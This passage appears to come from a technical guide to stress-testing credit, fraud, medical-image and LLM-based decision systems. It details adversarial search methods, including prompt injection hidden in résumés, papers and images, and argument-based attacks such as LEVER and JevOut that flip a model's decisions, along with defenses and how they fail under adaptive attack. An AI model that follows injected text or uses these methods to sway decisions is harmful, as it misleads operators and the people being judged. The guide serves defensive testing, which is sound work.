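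If the lender takes expenses from bank statements, Omar can change only the purpose code, and his score stays at −1.25. If the lender verifies the purpose instead, understating his expenses by $200 is no longer enough, but understating them by $287 brings his score to −1.387 and gets him the loan. Verifying expenses is therefore the better control, as long as no other purpose code has a much larger effect.

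The check also has to be strict. With this purpose code available, the lender can ignore discrepancies of at most $136. If it ignores discrepancies of up to $150, Omar can understate his expenses by $150 and change the purpose code, which brings his score to −1.40, just under the threshold.

### Search procedures, from manual to automated

The easiest procedure is to vary one field at a time. The tester tries each plausible value of a field, then restores the original before moving on to the next field. With 20 fields and five alternative values for each, this takes 100 queries per case. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that this procedure would find. In a model trained on German credit data, changing an applicant's checking account status from a balance below 200 marks to no account lowered the predicted risk from 0.275 to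 0.127 and turned a refusal into an approval.

Changing single fields misses combinations such as Omar's. Testing all pairs on the same form takes 4,750 queries, and testing all triples takes 142,500. When the effects add up, as in Omar's case, the tester can predict every pair from the single-field results and submit only the promising ones. With decision trees and neural networks, the effects may not add up. Two changes that each raise the risk may lower it together, so the tester has to run the pairs.

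Starting with applications that barely missed the threshold saves many queries. For a numerical field, the tester can then repeatedly halve the interval that contains the turning point. If understating expenses by $400 brings approval, the tester tries $200, then $100 or $300, and finds the turning point to within a dollar after nine queries. This works only if the risk falls steadily as expenses fall. The flip rate among near misses is higher than the rate among all applicants. If 10% of applicants are near misses, 40% of those flip and nobody else does, the overall rate is 4%.

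Automated methods can search many more combinations. Kireev and colleagues use a greedy method that needs only the score. It tries every allowed single-field change, keeps the one that improves the score most per dollar, and repeats from the new record. Keeping 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one changed the success rate by less than a percentage point. The edits usually cost no more than the cheapest possible ones, but a few cost over 100 times as much. A tester can therefore report that a $50 edit works, but not that it is the cheapest one that works. The method can also miss changes that help only in combination.

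Some systems return only "approve" or "refuse". Two common methods for testing them, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, start from an approved record and move it toward the applicant's own record while keeping the approval. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), HopSkipJump flipped about four times as many decisions as Boundary Attack, though with larger changes. Making the methods follow the table's rules added little time.

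A tester with full access to a neural network can calculate how the score responds to a tiny change in every field at once. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, describe two methods that build on this:

1. CAPGD moves all editable fields a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error. It penalizes broken rules and repairs the record after each step.
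2. CAA runs CAPGD first and then applies a slower genetic search to the cases that remain. The genetic search keeps a population of altered records, recombines them and favors those with a better score, smaller changes and fewer broken rules. It also works on decision trees, where CAPGD does not.

A tester without access to the system's internals can train a second model to imitate the system's past answers, alter records until the second model's score changes, and then submit the altered records to the real system.

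A failed search doesn't prove that no edit works. When Djilani and colleagues ran the genetic search for 200 rounds instead of 50, the share of phishing addresses that two models still caught fell by more than half. A report that a system withstood an attack should therefore give the method and the number of steps.

### Results on credit and fraud models

In an early study, *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019), Ballet, Renard and colleagues assumed that a loan officer would look closely at an applicant's income but not at the number of pets. They therefore favored changes to fields that an expert would probably ignore, using each field's correlation with the outcome to estimate how much attention the expert would pay to it. On four public credit datasets, they changed the model's decision in 86% to 97% of test cases. However, they had full access to the models and dropped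 fields whose categories had no natural order. They also treated whole numbers as continuous, so some altered records may have been impossible.

Cartella and colleagues tried three existing attacks on 82 risky applications that their model correctly refused. None succeeded at first, because the software assumed a threshold of 0.5 and stopped searching too early. Once they entered the model's actual threshold of 0.192, all three attacks flipped every application. With HopSkipJump, one of the three attacks, 87% of the values were unrealistic. After they enforced valid values and held four fields fixed, including age and credit history, the success rate was still 100%. The model was small and not very accurate, so this is weak evidence about commercial lenders, but entering the wrong threshold could mislead a tester of any system.

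They also tested a real fraud detection system, whose details they kept confidential. They used an imitation model to prepare 44 altered fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six of the 44 (13.6%) without a human check.

TabularBench made such results easier to compare by testing over 200 models under the same rules. The table shows its results for five types of neural network on Lending Club data, without additional synthetic data. The figures are the percentage of bad loans each model caught before and after CAA altered the applications.

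| Model | Standard training, before attack | Standard training, after attack | Trained on altered cases, before attack | Trained on altered cases, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With standard training, the five models performed almost equally well before the attack. Afterward, STG still caught most of the bad loans and RLN caught none. A lender choosing by performance before the attack would have had no reason to prefer STG.

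Newer models have the same problem. *Tabular foundation models* learn general patterns from large numbers of synthetic tables, then receive labeled example rows along with each new case. Djilani and colleagues tested two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on the same loan data. The share of bad loans they caught fell from about 60% to 9% for one and 10% for the other. The share caught by XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, fell from 68% to 10%.

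An attacker may not need access to the target system. Djilani and colleagues altered loan applications to fool one model, VIME, and then submitted them to other models. XGBoost caught 10% of these bad loans and TabICL 9%, about as few as when the researchers attacked each model directly. Applications altered to fool STG were much less effective against other models. If applications altered using one substitute model don't change the real system's decisions, the tester should try other substitutes before concluding that the system is safe.

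An attacker can also tamper with the example rows. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) added an artificial marker to 10 of 2,000 example rows of network traffic and labeled those rows harmless. TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL then classified at least 95% of malicious traffic with the same marker as harmless, while remaining highly accurate on ordinary traffic. A lender that uses recent applications as examples therefore has to control who can add or relabel them.

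Attacks with fewer options do much less damage. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested three models on nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans. Their full-access attacks could change only four numbers: income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance and the share of the credit limit in use. Under the two simplest of these attacks, a logistic regression flagged 15,947 applicants as likely to default, down about 7% from 17,232. The chance that it ranked a good loan above a bad one fell only from 90% to 86%.

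The difference from TabularBench's results probably has more to do with how freely the search could change inputs and how long it kept trying than with the quality of the models. Either result could mislead a reader who applied it to a lender whose applicants can edit different fields.

### Are these edits realistic?

A common and partly valid objection to such studies is that real applicants could not make the edits. Nassiri and colleagues allowed changes to every field in their attacks on individual records, and they note that some of the altered records may not correspond to traffic anyone could send. Even a limit that sounds small can allow large changes. Niewzwaag and colleagues allowed changes of up to a tenth of a field's range, and the highest annual income in their raw data is $8.7 million. If they had not removed extreme values, the limit would have allowed an income increase of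 about $870,000.

Unrealistic tests can also make a system look safer than it is. Zeng and colleagues attacked the same neural network on Lending Club data in two ways. When they searched without rules and then discarded the impossible records, they were left with an average of 3.7 valid flips. When they enforced the rules and the fixed fields during the search, with the same limit on the size of the changes, they found 2,832.3, because the search no longer wasted effort on impossible records. Simonetto and colleagues found that, under standard training, a model's resistance to attacks without rules was unrelated to its resistance to attacks that followed them. Testers should therefore build the rules into the search.

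Many of these studies also count every flip as a success for the attacker, even if the altered case deserves a different decision. Kireev and colleagues explicitly do not require the altered case to deserve the same decision as the original. If the search is allowed to reduce the loan amount, for instance, an approval may be correct, because a smaller loan is easier to repay. A tester has to remove such edits before treating the flip rate as a measure of manipulation.

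Testers can compare targeted edits with random edits of the same size. On one dataset, Nassiri and colleagues found that small targeted changes flipped TabICL's decisions 35 percentage points more often than random ones. With changes ten times as large, the difference almost disappeared. At that size, an attacker gains little from searching for the right edit, but ordinary data errors could flip decisions about as often as an attack. This is a problem with consistency rather than manipulation.

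### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

To check consistency, testers often have to change fields that an attacker cannot. Starting in 2017, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to estimate which welfare recipients were likely to commit fraud. According to PS News (2023), the city trained it on 12,707 past investigations. The model scored roughly 30,000 recipients, and officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) lists age, sex and marital status among the inputs, and Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* adds mental health history and hobbies.

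Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model through freedom-of-information laws, and the city accidentally gave them the training data too. They rebuilt the system and tested how it produced its scores. According to a summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, they found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. In Lighthouse Reports' account (2023), the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell called its predictions essentially "random guessing". Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, after outside auditors warned of biased results and found that recipients could not tell whether it had flagged them.

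A search for manipulation would keep sex fixed, for example, but an invariance test changes it on purpose. The other rules still apply, so a tester who changes "married" to "single" must also remove the partner's income, or the system will score a household that cannot exist. Because the result would then reflect both changes, the tester should choose a case in which the partner has no income.

### Remedies and their cost

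Verifying a field leaves the model unchanged but takes staff time and slows down honest applicants. Operators can avoid that by removing the fields that people can manipulate, if the model performs well enough without them. Kireev and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy:

| Task | With all fields | Without editable fields | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
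| Detecting card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting home loan defaults | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Removing the fields that people can change barely reduces the bot detector's value, but the home loan model would lose most of its value, partly because the researchers assumed that applicants could change 28 of its 33 fields. A lender with a model like this should first find out which of those 28 fields it can verify.

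Another remedy is to force the score to move in only one direction as a field changes. XGBoost and similar tools can guarantee, for example, that more debt never lowers the predicted risk. This prevents the reversals that directional tests are designed to detect, but it would not have stopped Omar, because lower expenses are supposed to lower his risk. It also does not apply directly to purpose codes, which have no natural order. The guarantee can reduce accuracy where the real relationship changes direction, so the operator should train the model with and without it and compare the results.

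*Adversarial training* adds altered cases with their correct answers to the training data. Zeng and colleagues found it to be the strongest defense they tested. Limiting extreme values was unreliable, which makes sense because an edit like Omar's $200 is not extreme. In the TabularBench results above, adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN far more robust without reducing the number of bad loans they caught, but it made TabNet stop catching bad loans altogether.

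Adversarial training also protects mainly against the attacks in the training data. Niewzwaag and colleagues found that the protection carried over well between two closely related attacks but only weakly to random corruption of the fields. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection. Some of their models separated good from bad loans better after an attack than before it, with a ranking measure of up to 0.98 compared with about 0.90 on unaltered loans. An attack adds no information about who will repay, so these models had probably learned to recognize traces of the attack itself. Their higher score is therefore little evidence of how they would handle an applicant who edits the form in another way.

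To limit the loss of accuracy, Kireev and colleagues trained models to resist edits only where the attacker stood to gain more than a chosen amount. On home loans, even a very permissive setting lowered the attack's success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy. However, an attacker with a much larger budget could still profit from models trained against an attacker with a small one. Operators who use this method therefore need a realistic estimate of what a favorable decision is worth.

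### Medical images

An attack on a medical image uses the same search but changes pixels instead of record fields. A common rule is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount, so that the image looks the same to a clinician. This rule excludes some harmless changes, since, as Ballet and colleagues note, a slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person although many of its pixel values differ greatly. A tester should therefore also try rotation, cropping, file compression and changes in brightness, which all occur in ordinary use.

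Samuel Finlayson and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (2019). They had earlier attacked three classifiers that looked for eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and skin cancer in photographs of moles. With full access to the classifiers, they reduced the accuracy of all three from around 90% to zero by making changes too small to notice. They argued that the most likely manipulators were insiders with a financial motive, such as a clinic that needs an insurer's software to approve a procedure. One remedy they proposed was to store a digital fingerprint of each image when the camera or scanner takes it. Like a verified field, the fingerprint exposes later edits, but it does not help if someone manipulates the scene before taking the picture.

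Later researchers changed what medical images appeared to show. Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues (2019) used a neural network to add and remove tumors in lung scans, deceiving both radiologists and screening software. Qianwei Zhou and colleagues (2021) altered mammograms so that healthy ones looked cancerous and cancerous ones looked healthy. Their diagnostic model's output changed in 69% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. A model that reports a convincing fake tumor is responding correctly to the image, just as a credit model responds correctly to a false but plausible income. Making the model less sensitive would risk missing real tumors, so the remedy has to be a check on where the image came from.

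General models that accept both images and text can also read words in a picture. Jan Clusmann and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in medical images, in text too small or faint for people to notice easily. These instructions could make all four models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overlook visible tumors. Those models are now outdated, but testers of any system that reads text in images should include hidden words among the changes they try.

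## Changing text and documents that a language model reads

A tester can list every field on a loan form but not everything an applicant might write in a cover letter, so tests of a system that reads documents have to start from kinds of text. The most useful way to sort these kinds is by what they add to the case, because that determines whether a changed decision would be an error.

Take an invented tool that screens applicants for a bookkeeping job. The job requires three years of experience and Lena's résumé shows two, so the tool should reject her. Someone could add six kinds of text to her file:

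| What the text adds | Example | Could it make an interview the right decision? |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the model | A line telling the software which result to return | No |
| A claim of authority | A note that presents itself as a waiver from the head of HR | Only if the waiver is genuine, which the text alone cannot establish |
| A new fact | A third year of bookkeeping at another firm | Yes, if it is true |
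| A bare opinion | A former colleague's view that Lena deserves an interview | No |
| Background detail | A remark that office staff in small firms often help with the accounts | No |
| A new reading of known facts | An argument that two busy years are worth three quiet ones | No, if the rule means what it says |

Real documents often mix these kinds, which can be hard to tell apart. A remark about office staff in general is background, but the same remark about Lena's own employer adds a fact. A tester who adds one kind at a time can see which one changed the decision.

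### Instructions and claims of authority in résumé screening

*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in material that a model is only supposed to evaluate. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested it on résumé screeners built from four general language models. They wrote 210 résumés, 15 versions for each of 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to surgeon. To create the versions, they followed Castleman and colleagues' method of removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. They asked the screeners for decisions in six formats: shortlist or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four.

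The question format affected what a test could detect. MiniMax-M3 scored a software engineer's résumé 72.0 on average, and 59.5 after three required qualifications were removed. When asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted both versions every time. A tester who looked only at the yes/no answers might conclude that the model resists manipulation, when those answers failed to reflect differences that should matter.

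In the first manipulation test, an unauthorized staff member asked the screener to drop a requirement and shortlist the candidate. Models given only the hiring rule complied about 65% of the time. Adding a statement that no user could change the rule, or a list of users who could, reduced this to 6%. Also marking the user's message by replacing its spaces with a special symbol reduced it to about 1%.

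A total ban and a list of permissions performed about equally well against these requests, but a company may want its HR director to grant exceptions, which only the list allows. With permissions and marking together, three of the four models followed every request from an authorized user. The application supplied the user's identity separately from the message, so claiming to be an administrator rarely worked. Software could avoid the remaining 1% by checking permissions before a request reaches the model.

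Roy and colleagues then hid instructions at the top, middle or end of the résumé. Some demanded a result, some claimed that a manager had approved an exception, and some told the model to accept related experience in place of the required kind. The best protections reduced compliance with these instructions from about 96% to below 6%. A warning that the résumé was evidence and not a source of instructions stopped every attempt on GPT-OSS-120B, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying even with both the warning and the marking. An operator therefore can't assume that a protection that works on one model will work on another.

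Some researchers, like job applicants, have tried this. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers by authors at 14 institutions. The instructions, in white text or tiny print, asked AI reviewers for favorable reviews. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who let AI do their work. The report showed that people with a motive were already making such edits, but not how often the edits changed a review.

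### Order effects and faulty reasons

Changing the order of the candidates can also change a decision, even when no text is added. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to choose the better of two candidates, all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. Both chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when it came first. With four candidates, the strongest was most likely to be chosen when it came last, and less likely the closer it was to the top.

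Applicants rarely control the order in which the model reads their files, so the effect of order is mainly a consistency problem. Software usually sets the order by sorting files by name or date. An operator can ask the model about each pair in both orders and send the pair to a person if the answers disagree. This doubles the number of queries.

The models also had to say which qualifications a candidate met and why. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 attacks on decisions that originally went against the attacker's wishes. The decision reversed in 93 of them, and all 93 had a new fault in the justification. Some models marked a missing qualification as met. In one case, a model rejected a candidate and then explained why the candidate belonged on the shortlist. Among the 2,098 decisions that did not change, only 8 had a new fault in the justification.

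The first result is not very surprising, because if the résumé doesn't support the new decision, the model's defense of it has to misstate the résumé or contradict itself. A reviewer can spot a contradiction by reading the output, but has to open the résumé to discover that a qualification is missing. Typed decision models give no reasons, so their reviewers don't even have contradictions to look for.

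### Do injected instructions work on typed decision models?

A typed decision model can return only one of the permitted answers, but an injected instruction could still change which one it returns. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested this with 510 situations in which a software assistant has just read a document or message containing a malicious request. Jev had to choose the assistant's next action, usually from three options: finish the user's task, use the same tool again or use the tool that the attacker wanted. It chose the attacker's tool in 9 cases (1.8%). When the malicious request also included a phrase about ignoring earlier instructions, which helps attacks on some chat models, Jev never chose the attacker's tool.

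Wu and Lim also let a program improve the malicious text using the probabilities that Jev returned. The program tried 24 of 72 combinations of fixed openings, endings and repetitions, and kept a new version only if it raised the probability of the attacker's choice by at least 0.01. The attack's success rate rose to 3.5%. The search was limited because the program could not write anything new.

Other researchers got very different results. *FlipJev* (2026) reports that common injection methods flipped none of Jev's correct, confident decisions. In *DecisionRobust* (2026), four fixed texts, each tried in two places, together flipped 54.4% of Jev's correct decisions. In *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), instructions written for the individual case succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on three tasks. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed commands flipped 8% to 10% of decisions,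 and a revised version reached 92% by searching for better wording.

| Test | How the researchers chose the text | Success on Jev |
|---|---|---|
| *FlipJev* | Common injection methods, tried on correct and confident decisions | 0% |
| Wu and Lim | Requests from an older test for chat models | 1.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, first version | One fixed command | 8.1–10.1% |
| *DecisionRobust* | Best single text and position | 31.6% |
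| *DecisionRobust* | Any of four texts in either of two positions | 54.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, revised version | Commands refined by a search | 92.0% |
| *Hidden Risks of Jev* | Instructions written for each case | 97–100% |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differed and so did the counting. Wu and Lim counted only decisions that matched the attacker's chosen action, while Hu and colleagues counted any flip. Still, the results fit a pattern in which ready-made text often fails and text adapted to the case usually succeeds. A report that a typed model "resists prompt injection" therefore means little if the tester tried only a list of well-known phrases.

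The position of inserted text can matter as much as its wording. In the first version of their study, Hu and colleagues inserted commands into different parts of the question that the developer sends to Jev. The commands flipped 15.3% of decisions when placed in the field that states the question, and 2.6% when placed in the field that defines the answers. Outsiders normally can't write in either field, but some developers paste a customer's words into the question. A tester should check for places where this happens before trying any attack.

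Hu and colleagues also put an opinion in an extra field that Jev's format does not provide for, and almost nothing changed. The service did not bill additional tokens for any of the 1,624 requests with extra fields, so it had apparently discarded the text before the model could read it. A tester should confirm that each edit reached the model before counting an unchanged decision as a pass.

### How a search finds text that works

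A filter that catches instructions may miss an ordinary opinion or background remark. Hu and colleagues appended an outside observer's opinion that a particular wrong answer was right. The opinion contained no facts, commands or claims of authority, but Jev changed 12.1% of its decisions. It changed 2.2% when they appended an unrelated note, and 1.0% when they repeated the request unchanged as a baseline.

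Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *JevOut*, searched for background details that would redirect a decision. Their test covered 508 questions that Jev had answered correctly, on subjects from general knowledge to legal arguments. The search worked as follows:

1. It fixed a target, the wrong answer that Jev considered most probable.
2. A language model wrote a sentence of background that made the target seem more plausible, and chose where to insert it.
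3. A second language model, which did not know the target, checked that the sentence fitted in and left the correct answer unchanged.
4. Jev answered the question with the added sentence, and the search recorded how close the target came to winning.
5. The next round added further sentences to the most promising versions, while some attempts started again from the original.

The measure in step 4 is

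*m* = ln(*p*ₜ / *p*ₒ)

where *p*ₜ is the probability of the target and *p*ₒ that of its strongest competitor. The target wins when *m* is above zero. Suppose the correct answer starts at 0.90 and the target at 0.08, so *m* is −2.42. If a sentence changes the probabilities to 0.70 and 0.27, *m* rises to −0.95. The decision is the same, but the search has learned that the sentence is worth building on.

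An operator could make this a little harder by withholding the probabilities. On 140 decisions, a search that used the probabilities to choose which versions to extend succeeded 7.1 percentage points more often than one that used only the selected answer.

Within 64 queries per question, the full search redirected 61.4% of Jev's correct decisions to the target. (Sentences that failed the check did not count as queries.) Xu and colleagues also ran three simpler methods on the same questions:

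| Method | Queries allowed | Decisions redirected |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral sentence | 1 | 2.2% |
| One sentence written to favor the target | 1 | 16.9% |
| Separate attempts to favor the target | 64 | 48.0% |
| Full search | 64 | 61.4% |

The neutral sentence is the control. Any added text might disturb a model a little, so a reader needs the control to tell how much of the effect came from what the sentence was written to do. However, the neutral sentence had one attempt and the full search had 64. Because 64 neutral sentences would probably have redirected more decisions than one, the aim of the text probably doesn't account for the whole difference between 2.2% and 61.4%. Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of aiming at a target, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of building on earlier attempts. A tester who plans to run a long search should give the neutral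 control the same number of queries.

The attack also redirected 86% of 70 choices Jev made about which tool a software assistant should use next, compared with 40% of 80 decisions about legal arguments. Choosing tools is therefore not inherently safe from manipulation, even though Wu and Lim's 1.8% came from a similar task. However, the background sentences in this test were in the user's own message, where relying on them is more reasonable than it would be in an outside document.

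Wang and colleagues' attack, LEVER, added comments that the application labeled as external and that could not introduce new facts. The comments could make four kinds of argument: reinterpret a fact in the record, propose an additional step of reasoning, suggest another reading of the criterion, or present a wrong answer as better supported. A separate language model discarded any comment that added a fact, gave an order or claimed authority. The search extended the comments that had moved Jev furthest toward a wrong answer. Once a decision flipped, the search removed every comment that was not needed to flip it.

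LEVER flipped 75 of 216 correct decisions (34.7%), and each success took 14.3 queries on average. Wang and colleagues counted only clear flips. When the correct answer to a yes/no question was "no", for example, the probability of "yes" had to reach 0.60. Under the same rule, a neutral note flipped 1.4% of decisions, no more than repeating the request did. The attack's success depended mostly on its four ways of arguing, not on its search procedure. On a subset of 59 questions, replacing the four ways with one general instruction to persuade reduced flips from 21 to 5, while choosing among the four at random worked as well as the attack's own selection method.

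The attack worked best on questions that called for overall judgment. It flipped 66% of decisions about long stories, such as who committed a murder, but only 22% of yes/no answers about a short passage. So "Is this applicant suitable?" is probably easier to manipulate than "Does the résumé show three years of bookkeeping?" When Wang and colleagues used a stronger language model to write the comments, the share of all decisions in the subset that flipped and also passed an independent check for new facts rose from 34% to 58%, so the 34.7% is not an upper limit.

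Hu and colleagues' revised version allows a rough comparison between categories of text, because they searched for wording in each one. A language model proposed edits in batches of 24 and received the results of each batch before proposing more.

| Text | Fixed text, one attempt | Text found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to override the task | 8.9% | 92.0% |
| Claim of authority | 10.1% | 86.1% |
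| Flawed reasoning | Not tested | 77.2% |
| Irrelevant background | 2.2% | 67.4% |
| Opinion | 12.1% | 57.5% |
| Rewording | 1.5% | 8.0% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, and the researchers did not always put the text in the same place, so the exact differences mean little. But the ranking changed substantially, with opinions being the strongest fixed text but among the weaker ones after a search. A tester who used the fixed results to decide which attacks to focus on would have chosen badly. Only rewording, which adds nothing to the case, remained fairly harmless.

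The higher figures also depend on whether the edits left the correct answer unchanged. Hu and colleagues had language models check this, and compared some of the checks with 52 judgments by another model. The first check agreed with that model 75% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.14. A stricter second check reached 0.41. Counting every edit the checks removed as a failed attack lowers the overall success rate from 46.3% to 32.3%, but does not correct for bad edits the checks missed.

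### What should count as a successful manipulation?

Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues disagree about this, and their disagreement affects how to read most of the figures above.

Xu and colleagues asked three people to judge 250 text additions that had redirected decisions in attacks on Jev and three other systems. The judges did not know which answer the attacker wanted. For 91.6% of the additions, a majority found that the text was natural, that the original answer was still the only correct one and that no decisive new evidence had appeared. For 100 additions that had failed to redirect a decision, the figure was 93.0%. The similar rates suggest that the attack did not work mainly by changing the correct answer.

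Wang and colleagues reran Xu and colleagues' attack and had a language model check the successes for new facts. It found them in 99 of 125 successes, and only 24 passed all its checks. Two human annotators then examined 30 of the successes, and both flagged a new fact in 17 of them, compared with none of 30 successful LEVER attacks. Counting only the successes that passed the language model's checks, LEVER flipped 30.1% of decisions and Xu and colleagues' attack flipped 10.9%.

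Both sets of findings can be true because the two groups applied different rules. Suppose someone adds to Lena's file that she also kept the accounts at her brother's shop for one summer. Two years and a summer are still less than three years, so rejection is still correct and the addition is valid under Xu and colleagues' rule. It is invalid under Wang and colleagues' rule because it is a new fact, whatever its effect on the correct decision.

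| | Xu and colleagues' rule | Wang and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | Allowed if the correct answer stays the same | Never allowed |
| Where the text goes | Inside the record, without a label | After the record, labeled as external |
| What someone has to judge | Whether the original answer is still the only correct one | Whether the text says anything new about the case |
| What the success rate measures | How often details that shouldn't be decisive mislead the model | How often argument alone misleads the model |
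| Main weakness | The judges may overlook a change in the correct answer | The rule excludes many real errors |

So Wang and colleagues showed that the decisions in the 99 successes with new facts might have been legitimate, but not that they were correct. Xu and colleagues' rule, however, requires someone to solve every altered case again. That is manageable for exam questions with known answers but much harder for hiring, where experts disagree. The 15 specialists whom Roy and colleagues consulted agreed with the intended ranking of two résumés only 80% of the time.

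The repeated attack also differed somewhat from the original. Only one of its three sets of questions, the long stories, came from a dataset that Xu and colleagues had used. The gap in pass rates between LEVER and the other attack was largest on the long stories, where 40 of 44 LEVER successes passed the check, compared with 2 of 40 for the other attack.

Which rule a tester should use depends on who could write the text. Applicants can put true but insufficient details in their own résumés, and the system should handle those correctly, so Xu and colleagues' rule fits better there. The stricter rule gives clearer evidence of a fault when the text is a comment by an outsider and nobody has verified its facts. A tester who records whether each successful text adds a fact can report the success rate under each rule from a single search.

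### Defenses that let the model read the text

Most defenses leave outside text in the input and try to limit its influence. Testers can evaluate these defenses in two ways. In a *replay test*, the tester resubmits text that worked on the unprotected system, this time with the defense switched on. In an *adaptive test*, the tester repeats the whole search for text that works, this time against the protected system, as an attacker would after noticing that the old text no longer works.

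Wang and colleagues ran a replay test and an adaptive test with LEVER on Jev. The replay test used all 75 successful attacks, and the adaptive test used a subset of about 60 questions.

| Defense | Replayed attacks blocked | Flips in a new search, without and with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that comments are unverified opinions | 41 of 75 | 20 and 14 |
| Put boundary markers around the comments | 43 of 75 | 20 and 14 |
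| Replace the spaces in the comments with a symbol | 37 of 75 | 21 and 16 |
| Repeat the question after the comments | 31 of 75 | 21 and 13 |
| Send low-confidence answers to a person | 48 of 75 | 21 and 13 |
| Discard comments that seem to reinterpret the rule | 49 of 75 | 21 and 8 |

Boundary markers blocked 57% of the replayed attacks but reduced successful new attacks by only 30%. The last defense held up best because it removed many of the comments that proposed another reading of the criterion. But the search then found other ways of arguing, which accounted for six of its eight remaining successes. Each adaptive test was a single run on a small sample, so the ranking of the defenses is uncertain. Still, protection fell enough between the replayed and new attacks that an operator should not rely on a replay test alone.

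Replacing spaces with a symbol worked far better in Roy and colleagues' study, at least on some models. Their attacks contained instructions, and the symbol marked the text whose instructions the model should not follow. LEVER's comments contain no instructions, and they still influenced the model even though the application had already labeled them as external. Roy and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapted to the protection, so their 1% and 6% figures apply only to replayed attacks.

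Results on one model poorly predict results on another. Telling the model to distrust comments blocked 55% of replayed attacks on Jev but only 2 of 57 on a small open model called strands-decider. Marking the spaces was the most effective prompt change on three of the five other models and the least effective on a fourth.

An attacker can also use confidence cut-offs to create extra work for reviewers. Hu and colleagues added an observer's opinion to 405 cases that Jev had answered with a confidence of at least 0.8. Confidence fell below 0.8 in 38% of them, usually without a change in the decision. An operator who sends such cases to a person could face a long queue of decisions that were already right. The same cut-off already sent 18.7% of ordinary answers to review, and it missed 24% of the flips that the opinion caused.

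A determined attacker can also make a model give wrong answers with high confidence. In the revised version, Hu and colleagues used a search to find instructions that changed answers Jev had originally given correctly and confidently. After the attack, Jev's confidence was still above the cut-off for 42% of the answers, and 98% of those were wrong. A cut-off chosen on ordinary cases therefore gives little indication of the error rate under attack.

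### Asking again without the outside text

Wang and colleagues propose a defense that doesn't require the model to resist persuasion. Their *Provenance Gate* relies on the application knowing who supplied each piece of text. It sorts additions to the record into authorized ones, such as a confirmed employment record, and unauthorized ones, such as a stranger's comment. It then works in three steps:

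1. It asks the model for a decision on the record and the authorized additions, leaving out everything else.
2. If this differs from the decision with all the text included, the unauthorized text caused the change. The gate reports it and keeps the decision from step 1.
3. If the authorized additions themselves changed the decision, the gate asks the model whether they changed the facts or the rule. It accepts a change of facts and sends an apparent change of rule to a person.

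The gate has to query the tool again even when the decision seems not to have changed. Suppose the tool has already rejected Lena. Her former employer then confirms a third year of bookkeeping, a hostile comment arrives at the same time, and the tool rejects her again. The second query shows that the employer's letter alone would have got her an interview, but the comment canceled its effect.

The gate blocked all 75 replayed attacks on Jev, sending one of them to a person because the original score lay exactly between two levels. This is limited evidence for the gate, because the attacks started from correct decisions and the gate returned to them. Wang and colleagues relied on a short proof rather than a new search for attacks against the gate. The gate's output depends only on the record, the authorized additions and the question, so an attacker who controls none of these cannot change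 it, however persuasive the comment is.

The proof assumes that the model gives the same answer to the same input. Jev does this only approximately, so a case close to the threshold could still change by chance. The proof also assumes that the application labels every source correctly, so an attacker who can't get past the gate would go after the labels, perhaps through the connecting software that Dong and colleagues attacked. If the model makes a mistake without any outside text, the gate preserves it.

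Letting genuine updates through is a harder test for the gate. On 18 constructed records, each with one authorized change of fact, it held back none of the updates for Jev. It wrongly held back 45.5% of them for the smallest model tested, because that model often misclassified a change of facts as a change of rule. Operators who use a weak model can expect many unnecessary reviews.

An operator could get much the same protection by never showing unauthorized text to the model. The gate also records which comments would have changed a decision, and that record could reveal an attack or point to a genuine error. But if an employer collects references so that they can affect its decisions, both approaches prevent this unless an authorized reviewer confirms what the references say.

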